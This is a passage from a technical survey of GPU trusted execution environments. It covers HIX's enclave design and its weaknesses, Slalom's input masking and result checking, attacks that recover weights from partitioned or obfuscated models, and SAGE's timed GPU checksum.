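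### Copying data to the GPU

In HIX, the user enclave, the GPU enclave and the GPU share a key, so the GPU can fetch the user enclave's encrypted data directly from shared memory. Jang and colleagues call this the single-copy mechanism. The user enclave encrypts the data once, and the GPU decrypts it once. In a simpler design with separate keys, the GPU enclave would also have to decrypt the data and encrypt it again before copying it to the GPU, making four passes over the data instead of two.

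When the clinic's program copies a patient's record to the GPU, it calls the function cuMemcpyHtoD ("host to device"), and the following happens:

1. The user enclave encrypts a description of the request, including the size of the data, and places it in the shared memory. It then wakes the GPU enclave through a message queue.
2. The GPU enclave decrypts the description and accepts the request.
3. The user enclave encrypts the record, copies it into the shared memory and notifies the GPU enclave again.
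4. The GPU enclave tells the GPU to fetch the encrypted record by DMA. It writes this command to a buffer in the protected MMIO region.
5. The GPU enclave launches a decryption kernel. Running on the GPU's own cores, this kernel verifies the record and turns it into plaintext in GPU memory.
6. The GPU enclave reports that the copy is complete, and the user enclave can make its next request, such as launching the kernel that processes the record.

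In step 4, the GPU enclave can also write the encrypted record into GPU memory over MMIO instead of DMA. For large transfers, HIX divides the data into chunks and encrypts the next chunk while the current one is being transferred. To return results, a GPU kernel encrypts them, the GPU copies them to the shared memory, and the user enclave decrypts and checks them.

The host cannot read the key in GPU memory or replace the decryption kernel, because the page-table walker blocks the MMIO accesses that both attacks need. The GPU enclave writes commands to the protected MMIO region without encrypting them, because the processor and root complex keep other software out.

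The GPU enclave also has to detect when the GPU has finished. The prototype's driver does this by repeatedly reading a value over MMIO instead of using an interrupt, which the operating system would handle.

HIX requires all of a kernel's data to be in GPU memory before the kernel starts. Newer GPUs can fetch missing pages from main memory while a kernel is running, but each page would need encryption and an integrity check whenever it left the GPU. Jang and colleagues leave this for later work.

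### Several users on one GPU

The GPU enclave can serve several user enclaves at once. It agrees on a separate key with each, so one customer cannot decrypt another's transfers. It also creates a separate GPU context for each, so one customer's kernel cannot address another's data.

This separation depends on who manages the GPU contexts. According to *ZeroKernel*, a proposal for using commodity GPUs as secure processors, an attacker with kernel privileges can manipulate these contexts to redirect memory accesses or run arbitrary code within a running GPU kernel. In HIX, the GPU enclave manages the contexts instead of the operating system. But all customers have to trust the same enclave, and a flaw in its code could expose everyone's data.

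The contexts take turns on the GPU, which switches to another when the current one has no more kernels waiting. A customer with a steady supply of kernels could therefore delay the others. Jang and colleagues require the software that manages the GPU to erase memory after a program releases it, including the small memory that threads on a core share, so that one customer can't find another's leftover data.

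Switching between customers takes time, and one customer's work cannot use cores that another leaves idle. NVIDIA's Volta GPUs can run several customers' kernels simultaneously in separate address spaces. Jang and colleagues planned to use this feature, but their prototype's open-source driver did not support such recent cards.

### When the GPU enclave stops

The operating system can request that the GPU enclave shut down. The GPU enclave then aborts all work on the GPU, erases the data and returns the GPU to the operating system. It also notifies the user enclaves that they can no longer trust the GPU.

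A hostile operating system can instead kill the GPU enclave without warning, while the clinic's weights and patient records are still in GPU memory. The GECS and the TGMR table keep their entries, so the GPU still belongs to an enclave that no longer exists, and the first of the walker's four comparisons fails for every program. A new GPU enclave with the same code cannot take over either, because EGCREATE rejects a GPU that already has an owner.

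The GPU stays locked until someone switches the machine off and starts it again. According to Jang and colleagues, this cold boot resets the GPU's memory and registers and clears its entries in the two tables. Graviton's command processor can clear the memory without a restart, but a commodity GPU has no trusted component to do this once the GPU enclave is gone. Anyone who controls the operating system can therefore make the GPU unusable until the next cold boot, but cannot read the data in its memory or registers.

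## 2019: What HIX claimed and what its prototype showed

Jang and colleagues claim that HIX keeps a customer's data on the GPU secret and intact even if the attacker controls the host's privileged software. Their attacker runs the operating system and its drivers, can inspect main memory, and can change the address map that decides where each access goes. The claim rests on two assumptions, which they call axioms:

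1. The GPU and the SGX processor are trustworthy, and nobody attacks either of them physically.
2. SGX works, so nobody outside an enclave can alter its code or read its data.

They describe this as a minimal set, but their argument also requires the root complex, any PCIe switches and the driver code in the GPU enclave to work correctly. Attestation can show a customer that the driver code comes from the GPU's vendor, but not that it is free of bugs. Wu, Tian and Kim (2023), in *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*, estimate that the driver adds between 39,000 and 2 million lines of code to HIX's TCB, none of them formally verified. They also do not credit HIX with isolating GPU contexts from each other, although it creates a separate context for each customer.

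The threat model also assumes that the GPU has its own memory, which rules out GPUs that are built into the processor and share main memory with the operating system.

### Attacks from the operating system

An attacker can try to capture the GPU enclave's commands by registering a false pair of addresses or by changing the page table later. HIX checks the addresses in EGADD at registration and in the page-table walker afterwards. If the processor also removes old translations from the TLB, these checks cover every access that a program on the processor can make to the GPU's MMIO region.

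For DMA, however, HIX lets the operating system choose the buffers and configure the IOMMU, and relies on encryption to protect the data. An attacker who diverts the GPU's results gets only encrypted data, and if they feed false data to the GPU, the integrity check fails and the job aborts. Swapping the data after the check but before the GPU uses it also fails, because the GPU first copies the data into its own memory, which the host cannot reach, and the decryption kernel checks that copy.

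Rerouted PCIe traffic could do the most damage during set-up, when the GPU enclave might agree on a key with a device the attacker controls. The enclave therefore locks the route and then validates it. The lock covers only the registers that affect addresses and routing, so the operating system could probably still use other configuration registers to put the GPU into a low-power state mid-job. HIX does not try to prevent such interruptions, which would not reveal any data.

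HIX rejects an emulated GPU because the root complex reports only devices that are physically present. This argument is convincing for a whole physical machine. But cloud customers often rent a virtual machine, where the hypervisor presents its own PCIe layout and the GPU's number may differ from its physical one. Jang and colleagues don't explain how EGCREATE would match the two numbers without trusting the hypervisor.

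The last attack kills the GPU enclave while a customer's data is still on the GPU. HIX then keeps the GPU locked until a cold boot, which clears the GPU's memory and its entries in the two tables. An attacker who controls the operating system could instead try a warm restart, which reboots the machine without cutting its power. Jang and colleagues do not discuss this case. If a warm restart cleared the tables but left the GPU's memory intact, the next operating system could read the customer's data. A real HIX machine would have to keep the lock through such a restart or erase the GPU's memory first.

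The lock also causes problems when nobody is attacking, because a GPU enclave can crash. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *CRONUS*, cite long-term studies in which servers with accelerators had ten times as many faults as servers without them. They point out that HIX needs a cold reboot after a failure. Rebooting takes minutes and interrupts everyone else using the machine.

### A hostile device next to the GPU

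In their conference talk, Jang and colleagues state the premise behind HIX, which is that the processor handles every access that software makes to a device. But the operating system also controls other devices, such as disks, network cards and perhaps a second GPU, and can order one of them to read or write a given address by DMA. If that address belongs to the protected GPU, the request goes from device to device without passing through the MMU, where HIX makes its four comparisons.

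Ordinary devices can do this. The Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Peer-to-Peer DMA Support* describes a network card that transfers data directly to and from memory on a solid-state disk.

Suppose a disk and the protected GPU are connected to the same PCIe switch. The operating system tells the disk to save a block of data from an address in the GPU's memory. The switch looks up the address in its routing registers and forwards the request to the GPU. HIX has locked these registers, but the request works with their correct values, so the lock does not stop it. The disk could then store the clinic's weights in plaintext. The attacker could also have the disk write the attacker's commands into the GPU's command buffer.

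Two existing mechanisms could block such requests, but the operating system controls both. One is a group of PCIe settings called Access Control Services (ACS). According to the Linux kernel documentation, these settings determine whether traffic between two devices can pass through the switches without reaching the root port, where the switches connect to the host. The other is the IOMMU, which Zhu and colleagues describe as optional.

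The attack would not work on every machine. If the two devices connect to different root ports, the request has to pass through the host, and the PCIe specification does not define whether the host forwards it. Linux blocks such transfers by default unless the hardware is on a list of models known to support them. A hostile operating system could ignore the list, but it could not make hardware that lacks this support forward the request.

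Jang and colleagues mention transfers between devices only as a feature that HIX does not support. They do not treat them as an attack or name a component that would block them. Their threat model excludes PCIe packets injected with special hardware, but this attack needs only an ordinary disk and control of the operating system, which their attacker has. HIX could probably prevent the attack without changing the GPU. The root complex would have to discard other devices' requests to the GPU's addresses, and the lock would have to cover the ACS settings, so that switches send all such requests up to the root complex.

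### What HIX excludes

Jang and colleagues leave several other dangers outside their threat model, along with two features of newer GPUs:

- Physical attacks. Someone with access to the machine can read plaintext from GPU memory or inject packets into the PCIe link. Gu and colleagues name both as gaps in HIX, and Wang and Oswald add that an attacker might cool the memory chips so that their contents survive a restart. That would defeat the cold boot on which HIX relies after someone kills the GPU enclave.
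- Side channels. The operating system can still see when the user enclave makes a request and how much encrypted data it copies.
- Denial of service, such as refusing to schedule the enclave or using up the GPU's resources.
- Bugs in the customer's own code, both in the enclave and on the GPU.
- Direct transfers between GPUs. HIX can manage several GPUs, but only if they don't exchange data directly. A model that spans two GPUs would have to send its activations through main memory and encrypt them on the way.
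- Demand paging, which would let a running kernel fetch missing data. Without it, a program whose model does not fit into GPU memory has to load it in parts, with encryption each time.

Such exclusions are common. SGX's threat model also leaves out side channels, and Wu and colleagues exclude physical attacks too. But the exclusions matter more for a rented server than for a machine in the customer's own building. Researchers have also published attacks on SGX, which call the second axiom into question.

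### A prototype with emulated hardware

Jang and colleagues emulated HIX's changes to the processor and root complex in software rather than building the hardware. They did this by modifying KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, and QEMU, which emulates a computer's devices. Their prototype ran in a virtual machine on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-6700, a processor that supports SGX.

Intel processors can be set to hand control to the hypervisor whenever a virtual machine executes certain SGX instructions. The prototype used this feature to let KVM carry out the new EGCREATE and EGADD instructions and maintain the two tables. Software cannot add a step to the real page-table walker, so KVM made the four comparisons when the virtual machine accessed an address that had no valid entry in the hypervisor's own page tables. QEMU provided an emulated root port that discarded any attempt to change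 the GPU's addresses or route.

The prototype used a real GPU, an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 with 1.5 gigabytes of memory, which was already an old card in 2019. The researchers chose it because their driver, an open-source CUDA platform called Gdev, did not support newer cards. They modified Gdev to run in the GPU enclave and used the original, unprotected Gdev for comparison.

The prototype shows that the parts of HIX work together and that programs written for an interface much like CUDA's can run on it. It cannot show that HIX withstands an attack, because KVM and QEMU enforce HIX's rules in the prototype, and a hostile hypervisor is one of the threats HIX is meant to stop. Jang and colleagues describe their security assessment as qualitative. They reason through each attack in turn, but they give no formal proof and report no attempt to break into the prototype.

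The performance results are more informative, because encryption, decryption and communication between the enclaves all ran on real hardware. They don't include the overhead of the four comparisons, because KVM made them at different moments than a real page-table walker would. That overhead is probably small, because repeated accesses to the same page need no further check.

### Two calculations that move the same data

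The first tests added and multiplied square matrices of whole numbers. Both operations require copying two matrices to the GPU and one back, so they move the same amount of data, but multiplication takes far more computation. Adding two 11,264 × 11,264 matrices takes about 127 million additions. Multiplying them in the standard way takes about 1.4 trillion multiplications and nearly as many additions.

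The times are averages of five runs, in milliseconds:

| Matrix size | Data moved | Addition, Gdev | Addition, HIX | Multiplication, Gdev | Multiplication, HIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 48 MB | 251 | 259 | 511 | 521 |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 192 MB | 433 | 729 | 2,580 | 2,880 |
| 8,192 × 8,192 | 768 MB | 1,181 | 2,621 | 18,167 | 19,609 |
| 11,264 × 11,264 | 1,452 MB | 2,081 | 4,881 | 44,919 | 47,770 |

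With the largest matrices, addition took 2.35 times as long under HIX (Jang and colleagues round this up to 2.5), but multiplication took only 6.3% longer. HIX added almost the same amount of time to each, 2,800 milliseconds to addition and 2,851 to multiplication, because both moved 1,452 megabytes. With smaller matrices, it added 1,440 milliseconds to addition and 1,442 to multiplication when each moved 768 megabytes, and 296 and 300 when each moved 192 megabytes.

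These differences lie close to a straight line:

extra time in milliseconds ≈ 2 × megabytes moved − 88

This formula is an estimate from the times Jang and colleagues published. They do not give it themselves, and it applies only to their machine. The first term is the time needed to protect the data, about two seconds per gigabyte. The second is a fixed time saving, which explains why the smallest matrices took only 8 to 10 milliseconds longer under HIX even though protecting 48 megabytes should have added about 96 milliseconds.

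The saving comes from startup, which Jang and colleagues report is slightly faster under HIX, though they don't explain why. One possible reason is that the GPU enclave is already running and has initialised the GPU, while the original Gdev initialises it for each program. If so, the saving has nothing to do with security, and an unprotected driver that kept running in the background would achieve it too.

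### Nine short programs

The main result comes from Rodinia, a collection of test programs for GPUs. Jang and colleagues used nine of them and found that they were 26.8% slower on average under HIX, a figure they shorten to 26% in their summary. The programs differed widely:

| Program | Data moved | Gdev (ms) | HIX (ms) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 256.0 MB | 246 | 626 | +154% |
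| Back propagation | 159.8 MB | 325 | 590 | +82% |
| Needleman-Wunsch | 192.1 MB | 439 | 747 | +70% |
| Breadth-first search | 49.6 MB | 209 | 270 | +29% |
| SRAD | 48.4 MB | 780 | 952 | +22% |
| Gaussian elimination | 64.0 MB | 2,466 | 2,420 | −2% |
| LU decomposition | 32.0 MB | 272 | 219 | −19% |
| K-nearest neighbors | 0.5 MB | 179 | 97 | −46% |
| Hotspot | 12.0 MB | 212 | 108 | −49% |

Pathfinder, which searches for the path with the lowest total weight through a grid, slowed down the most because it moves 256 megabytes for a calculation that takes a fraction of a second. Gaussian elimination, a method for solving systems of equations, moves 64 megabytes but spends 88% of its time computing, so encryption adds little to its total running time. Jang and colleagues say in their talk that the overhead is higher when a program spends more of its time copying data and less of it computing.

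HIX's faster start lowers the 26.8% average. K-nearest neighbors, which finds the stored records most similar to a new one, moves almost no data, and its 82-millisecond gain is close to the 88 milliseconds in the formula. Hotspot and LU decomposition also ran faster for this reason, according to Jang and colleagues. The other six programs slowed by about 59% on average. Another way to correct for the faster start is to add 88 milliseconds to each of the nine HIX times, which raises the overall average to about 56%. Both figures are estimates from the published times, but they probably describe the slowdown from protection in short programs better than 26.8% does.

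For seven of the nine programs, the formula from the matrix tests predicts the extra time to within about 50 milliseconds. The largest exception is SRAD, which removes speckle from images. It took 172 milliseconds longer under HIX, but the formula predicts only 9. So something besides the amount of data also affects the extra time, although Jang and colleagues do not say what slowed SRAD down.

### Two and four users

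Jang and colleagues also ran the Rodinia programs for several users at once. The table gives average times relative to one user on unprotected Gdev:

| | Gdev, at the same time | HIX, at the same time | Gdev, one after another | HIX, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two users | 1.35 | 1.96 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Four users | 2.14 | 2.99 | 4.01 | 5.02 |

HIX was 45.2% slower than Gdev when two users shared the GPU and 39.7% slower with four, compared with 26.8% for a single user. Every protected transfer requires an extra kernel for encryption or decryption, so the GPU has to switch between users more often. Small pieces of data also provide too little work to keep all its cores busy.

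Under HIX, four users still finished sooner when they shared the GPU (2.99 units of time) than when they took turns (5.02). Jang and colleagues expected Volta GPUs, which can run several users' kernels at the same time, to reduce the overhead considerably.

### What the results suggest for neural networks

None of these tests ran a complete deep-learning model. The closest is back propagation, the method used to train neural networks, and its running time rose by 82%. But Rodinia's version moves 160 megabytes in a run that lasts well under a second, while a real training program would send the network's weights to the GPU once and then use them for hours.

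By the formula's rough estimate, a model with one gigabyte of weights, which would still fit on the GTX 580, would take about two seconds longer to load. If the clinic then used it for an hour, the delay would add less than 0.1% to the total time. Encrypting a prompt of a few kilobytes would take almost no time. Graviton's prototype added a similar delay per gigabyte, about 2.6 seconds, although it used a different GPU and cipher.

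Training continually sends new data to the GPU. A batch of 256 color images, each 224 pixels wide and high with one byte per color, is about 37 megabytes and would take about 75 milliseconds longer to transfer under HIX. If the GPU needs 300 milliseconds to process a batch, training becomes 25% slower, unless the program can prepare the next batch while the GPU processes the current one. If a GPU computed ten times faster but received encrypted data at the same rate, those 75 milliseconds would more than triple the time per batch. Encryption would therefore have to speed up along with the GPU to keep the slowdown at 25%. The same concern applies to NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, which also encrypt their inputs and outputs on the way through bounce buffers, as *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* explains.

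These estimates leave out the time spent launching kernels, which could matter more for a language model than the time spent loading its weights. Such a model launches many kernels for each word it generates, and under HIX each launch is a request from the user enclave to the GPU enclave. Jiang and colleagues classify these requests as slow because HIX encrypts them and waits for an acknowledgement before continuing. In Graviton's prototype, about 9 microseconds per launch noticeably slowed a small image-recognition network. Jang and colleagues do not report the time per launch for HIX.

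## From 2019: Sending an untrusted GPU only disguised data

HIX keeps the host's software away from the GPU, but it needs a new processor and root complex. Another approach leaves the GPU under the host's control and never gives it anything secret. A TEE on the processor disguises the data, sends the GPU only the heaviest arithmetic and removes the disguise from the results. This works on existing machines whose processors have a TEE.

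Neural networks suit this approach because most of their computation is in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. Between these layers are non-linear steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) found that these steps make up only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image-recognition network. Its system, presented at a conference in 2019, keeps the non-linear steps in an SGX enclave and sends every linear layer to the GPU.

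### Masking the input

Let W be a layer's weight matrix and x its secret input. Slalom handles the layer as follows:

1. Before any request arrives, the enclave picks a random vector r and computes Wr.
2. When the input arrives, the enclave sends x + r to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns W(x + r), which equals Wx + Wr.
4. The enclave subtracts Wr, which leaves Wx. It then applies the non-linear step and moves on to the next layer.

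The arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. If r is equally likely to be any value, then so is x + r, and the GPU learns nothing about x. Ordinary numbers would not hide x as well, because an unusually large sum would suggest a large x. The enclave must also use each r only once, because the host could subtract two inputs masked with the same r to get the difference between the original inputs.

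In a small example modulo 11, the rows of W are (3, 1) and (2, 5), the secret input x is (2, 1), and the enclave has picked r = (10, 4).

- In advance, the enclave computes Wr = (34, 40), which is (1, 7) modulo 11.
- It sends x + r = (12, 5), or (1, 5).
- The GPU multiplies this by W and returns (8, 27), or (8, 5).
- The enclave subtracts (1, 7) and gets (7, −2), or (7, 9).

Multiplying W by x directly also gives (7, 9), but the GPU only ever saw (1, 5).

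### Checking the answer

A hostile host could return a wrong result, so Slalom checks every result with a method that Freivalds published in 1977. The enclave picks a secret random vector s and computes t = sW in advance. To check a result y that should equal Wx, it tests whether s·y = t·x. A correct result always passes, because s·(Wx) and (sW)·x are the same number.

In the example, let s = (5, 3). Working modulo 11, t = (21, 20) ≡ (10, 9) and t·x = 29 ≡ 7. The correct result, y = (7, 9), gives s·y = 62 ≡ 7, which matches. Now suppose the GPU returns (8, 6) instead of (8, 5). After subtracting Wr, the enclave has y = (7, 10), which gives s·y = 65 ≡ 10. This doesn't match 7, so the enclave rejects the result.

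Some wrong answers pass the check. If the GPU returned (0, 0), the enclave would get (10, 4), and s·y would again be 7. But the host doesn't know s, so it can't pick such an answer on purpose, and any wrong answer has only a 1 in 11 chance of passing. Slalom uses a prime just below 2²⁴, draws the entries of s from about a million values and runs the check twice. For a network with 50 layers, the host's chance of getting a wrong result accepted is less than 1 in 22 billion.

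The check also takes little computation. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million multiplications, but checking its result takes only 8,192. The enclave can reuse the vector s because, unlike r, s never leaves the enclave, even in disguised form.

### What Slalom protects and what it costs

Slalom protects the inputs and the correctness of the results, but not the weights, which the GPU needs in plaintext. Tramèr and Boneh had in mind models that are public or belong to the cloud company. A clinic could use Slalom to protect patients' records that it sends to someone else's model, but not to keep its own model secret.

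Masking requires whole numbers, so Slalom multiplies weights and inputs by 256 and rounds them. A weight of 0.7 becomes 179. This lowers accuracy slightly, from 71.0% to 70.6% for VGG16 on the ImageNet test images and from 76.9% to 76.4% for ResNet-50, a newer network. The data also has to return to the enclave after every linear layer, which for VGG16 means moving more than 50 megabytes per image.

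Computing Wr takes the most work, as much as computing the layer itself, and the enclave has to do it again for every input. For secret inputs, Slalom therefore moves most of the enclave's work to quiet periods without reducing the total. That helps a service whose requests arrive irregularly, but not one that is always busy.

The researchers tested Slalom with an Intel Core i7-6700, the same processor model as in the HIX prototype, and an NVIDIA TITAN XP. The table shows how many times faster it was than running the whole network in the enclave, leaving out the time for computing Wr:

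| Network | Checking only | Masking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 | 13.0 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet, simplified | 6.4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| ResNets of various sizes | 6.6–14.4 | – | 4.4–9.0 |

MobileNet gains least because its designers had already minimized the arithmetic in each layer, leaving less to hand over to the GPU. The ResNet figures for both protections come from a preliminary version without proper values for Wr. SGX's small protected memory slows VGG16, but this explains only part of the gain, since checking alone made VGG16 up to 19.5 times faster on the same processor outside SGX. Slalom still gives up much of the GPU's speed. Without protection, the GPU ran MobileNet 56 times as fast as the enclave.

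Training remains an open problem for Slalom. The weights change after every batch, so the enclave would have to recompute Wr and t each time.

### Hiding the weights as well

Later designs try to keep the weights secret too, usually for a company that installs its model on customers' devices. The attacker is then the device's owner, who can read everything outside the TEE. Since the owner can also query the model, these designs aim only to prevent the owner from learning more than the model's answers reveal.

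Masking the weights the way Slalom masks inputs would save the TEE no work. If the GPU received W + R, where R is a matrix of random numbers, the TEE would have to subtract the product of R and each input from the GPU's result. It can't compute that product before the input arrives, and computing it afterward takes as much work as the original multiplication. Designers therefore use simpler disguises that the TEE can remove with little computation.

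*Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) keeps some randomly chosen layers in an SGX enclave and multiplies the weights of the others by secret numbers. This scales the GPU's results by a known factor, which the enclave divides out. To detect tampering, the enclave mixes test inputs that have known answers into the real data. The team reported up to 72.6% less delay than when the whole model runs in the enclave, and a 99.9% chance of detecting tampering within ten tests.

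ShadowNet, by Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), targets phones and uses TrustZone, the TEE in Arm processors. It multiplies each filter (a small block of weights) in a layer by a separate secret number and adds a random filter. It also masks the inputs, but leaves checking the results to methods like Slalom's. On five networks, it increased running time by 60% to 160%.

### Copying a model from its exposed parts

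Companies often start from a public model and train it further on private data, so an attacker can start from the same public model. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, used this approach to attack five kinds of split. They took a public model, replaced its weights with whatever the split exposed, and trained the result on answers from the protected model. They limited the attacker to fewer than 1% as many queries as there were training examples. Before attacking ShadowNet this way, they used the public model to undo its disguise and recovered 95% of the weights.

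The table gives the accuracy of the stolen copy in one case, ResNet18 on the CIFAR-100 images. The last column averages 12 combinations of model and dataset, relative to an attacker who can only query the model:

| What the TEE protects | Copy's accuracy | Average, relative |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28 |
| Last layer | 70.1% | 3.92 |
| First four layers | 78.0% | 4.03 |
| Largest 1% of weights | 74.8% | 3.91 |
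| 20% of layers, others scaled (SOTER) | 79.3% | 3.76 |
| Non-linear layers, others disguised (ShadowNet) | 78.5% | 4.28 |
| TEESlice | 10.9% | 1.23 |
| Whole model | 15.4% | 1.00 |

On average, ShadowNet was no better than leaving the models unprotected. The researchers also tested whether an attacker could tell which images were in the private training data. Random guessing would be right half the time. The attack was 1.16 times as accurate as guessing against SOTER. Against ShadowNet it was 1.39 times as accurate, the same as with no protection.

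Moving more of the model into the TEE helps, but to stop the copying, four of the splits would need to keep between 82% and 95% of the computation there on average. The amount varied so much between models and datasets that the owner would have to find it by experiment each time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to training the whole model on private data before splitting it, which leaves private information in every layer.

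### TEESlice

TEESlice, their own design, reverses this order. It uses a public model as a backbone and never changes the backbone's weights. The private knowledge goes into small additional pieces called slices, each 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it accompanies. A slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds its own output into a later one. Training starts with many slices and scores the importance of each. It then removes the least important slices step by step, with more training in between, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.

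The slices and the non-linear steps run in the TEE, and the GPU computes only the backbone's linear layers. TEESlice masks their inputs and checks their results as Slalom does. The backbone's weights are exposed to the GPU here too, but they are publicly available.

On average, only 4.95% of the computation had to stay in the TEE, and accuracy fell by 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, an older network that became more accurate. On a desktop computer with SGX and a GeForce GTX 1080, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second, compared with 2 to 8 when the whole model ran in SGX and 103 to 495 when it ran on the unprotected GPU. The GPU accounted for less than 3% of TEESlice's running time, so a faster GPU would barely speed it up.

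Zhang and colleagues say the protection equals that of keeping the whole model in the TEE, which somewhat overstates it. For VGG16 on the CIFAR-10 images, the stolen copy reached 31% accuracy against TEESlice, 15% against a fully protected model, and at least 81% against the other splits. With more queries, they found no significant difference between TEESlice and full protection. An extended paper, *TEESlice* (2024), reports a relative accuracy of 1.32 for the stolen copies, compared with 3.85 for the best earlier design.

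TEESlice only works if a suitable public model exists and the owner is willing to train around it. Many language models meet these conditions, because companies often adapt them with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The TEE could hold just these matrices, but *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this causes too much communication between the TEE and the rest of the machine. Their system protects only the matrices that would help a thief most and puts the others on the GPU. This is faster but again exposes weights that the owner trained on private data.

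### Running out of fresh masks

Slalom's precomputation is much harder for language models, because every token (a word or piece of a word) needs new masks. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured this for LLaMA-3 8B, a fairly small model. The enclave took more than two seconds per token to compute the effect of a fresh mask on just one matrix in each layer. At that rate, preparing for a 500-token summary would take over 16 minutes.

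Preparing about ten masks and adding them together in new random proportions each time is an insecure shortcut. The sums look random, but they all lie in a space with only about ten dimensions. Saini and colleagues exploited this to attack a design like TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the weights and masks some inputs. The attacker can choose what the TEE masks in this design, so feeding in zeros returns the masks alone, and about a dozen of these results reveal the whole space. The attacker can then filter the masks out of any message and see how the TEE shuffles the data. Recovering one layer's secrets took about six minutes for LLaMA-3 8B.

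SOTER's test inputs have the same weakness because the enclave mixes each one from ten stored inputs. An attacker who has identified the space these inputs lie in can answer the tests correctly and tamper with everything else. Freivalds' check avoids this problem because it sends the GPU no test inputs. Fresh masks would stop the attack on the weights, but they made the model 37 to 55 times slower than the shortcut. The first word of an answer took 187 seconds instead of 3.6.

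*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) avoids the precomputation. It hides prompts and intermediate values, but not weights. The TEE multiplies a batch of intermediate values, H, by a fresh random matrix, A, and the GPU multiplies the result by the weights, W. The TEE then applies the inverse of A to recover HW exactly. GELO does this only for three multiplications in each attention layer, where the model relates tokens to each other, and runs most other operations in the TEE.

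### Scrambled weights in transformers

Most disguises for the weights of transformers, the networks behind language models, shuffle the columns of a weight matrix or multiply them by secret numbers. Neither operation changes the direction of a column as a vector, and further training barely changes it. Suppose a public model has the column (3, 4), training turns it into (3.1, 4), and the TEE doubles it to (6.2, 8). The disguised column still points in almost the same direction as the public one.

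In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) built an attack on this, ArrowMatch. It pairs each disguised column with the public column closest to it in direction, which undoes the shuffling, and then corrects the lengths with a little training. Against five schemes, the attack did 1.67 times as well as one that could only query the model. The figure was 1.70 with no protection.

The same team proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret arrow to each column. This changes the columns' directions, and the TEE can undo it with only one extra matrix-vector multiplication. ArrowMatch then did only 10% better than it did against a model entirely inside the TEE. The team also argued that recovering the weights would require solving Learning with Errors, a problem cryptographers consider hard.

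In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. Every column contains some of the same secret arrow, so standard linear algebra can find and remove it, after which the columns match the public ones again. The attack matched at least 99.92% of the columns without any queries, and the rebuilt classification models agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. The researchers also found that ArrowCloak's hardness argument ran in the wrong direction. It rewrote ArrowCloak to look like Learning with Errors but did not show that breaking ArrowCloak would solve that problem.

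Using more secret arrows makes the attack less effective. With 512 of them, a rebuilt BERT model agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs in a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. But the TEE must remove all 512, which takes about 786,000 multiplications per token for a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, a common size in BERT. Multiplying by the matrix itself takes only about 590,000, so the TEE would do less work if it did the whole calculation without the GPU.

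*LoRO*, proposed by Xiong, Sun and colleagues in 2025, also hides the weights behind a limited number of secret arrows. They reported that stolen copies of the model worked no better than copies made only by querying it. In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that LoRO, ArrowCloak and several other schemes combine the same four operations: shuffling columns, scaling them, changing a few scattered weights and adding a small number of secret arrows. Their attack, Collapse, works against any mixture of the four. It compares several disguised versions of the same weights, which the attacker can collect because the TEE regularly changes its secret keys.

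Zhou and colleagues then added two operations that mix rows and columns with each other, which reduced Collapse to the level of a query-only attack on average. But they did not adapt Collapse to the new defence, and they do not claim it is secure in general. ArrowCloak had withstood ArrowMatch in a similar test, but an attack designed for ArrowCloak succeeded a year later.

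## 2021 to 2024: Designs for processors and GPUs already on sale

HIX requires changes to the processor and root complex. Between 2021 and 2024, several groups asked how much protection existing chips could provide. The GPU driver was a common obstacle. Moving it into an enclave, as HIX does, enlarges the TCB. Wu and colleagues also point out that most GPU drivers are proprietary, so outsiders may be unable to move them. Most of the newer designs leave the driver in the operating system and try to work without trusting it.

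### Timing a checksum on the GPU

A GPU without a secret key from the factory cannot sign evidence of which code it runs. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) uses a timed checksum instead, adapting a method already used on ordinary processors to NVIDIA's A100, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100. An SGX enclave on the host sends the GPU a random challenge. The GPU runs a program that computes a checksum over its own code, starting from the challenge, and the enclave checks both the checksum and how long it took. Because the program keeps the whole GPU busy, an attacker who changes it should either get the wrong checksum or answer too late.

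The program repeats four steps:

1. It reads a piece of its own code from a position that looks random and depends on the challenge.
2. It mixes this piece into the running checksum with shifts and additions, whose order affects the result.
3. It mixes in the address from which it has just read.
4. It overwrites a number inside one of its own instructions with a value from the checksum, then executes that instruction.

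Suppose an attacker alters one instruction so that the program later reveals the customer's key. The checksum would expose the change, so the attacker keeps the original instruction elsewhere and redirects reads of the altered position to it. But the attacker can't predict which read will hit that position, and so has to test every one. This adds at least one instruction to each of the program's 100,000 rounds. The attacker could instead run an altered copy of the program and point its reads at an intact original. Step 4 slows this attack too, because the attacker has to update the changing instruction in both copies in every round.

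Extra instructions cause a delay only if the GPU has no idle capacity to run them. The program therefore occupies all 108 of the A100's multiprocessors, the units that contain its cores, and uses all their registers. An attacker who needed another register would have to use slower memory, which takes about 30 clock cycles to access, compared with 4 for a register. A read from GPU memory takes 250 to 500 cycles, and the program does more checksum arithmetic during this wait.

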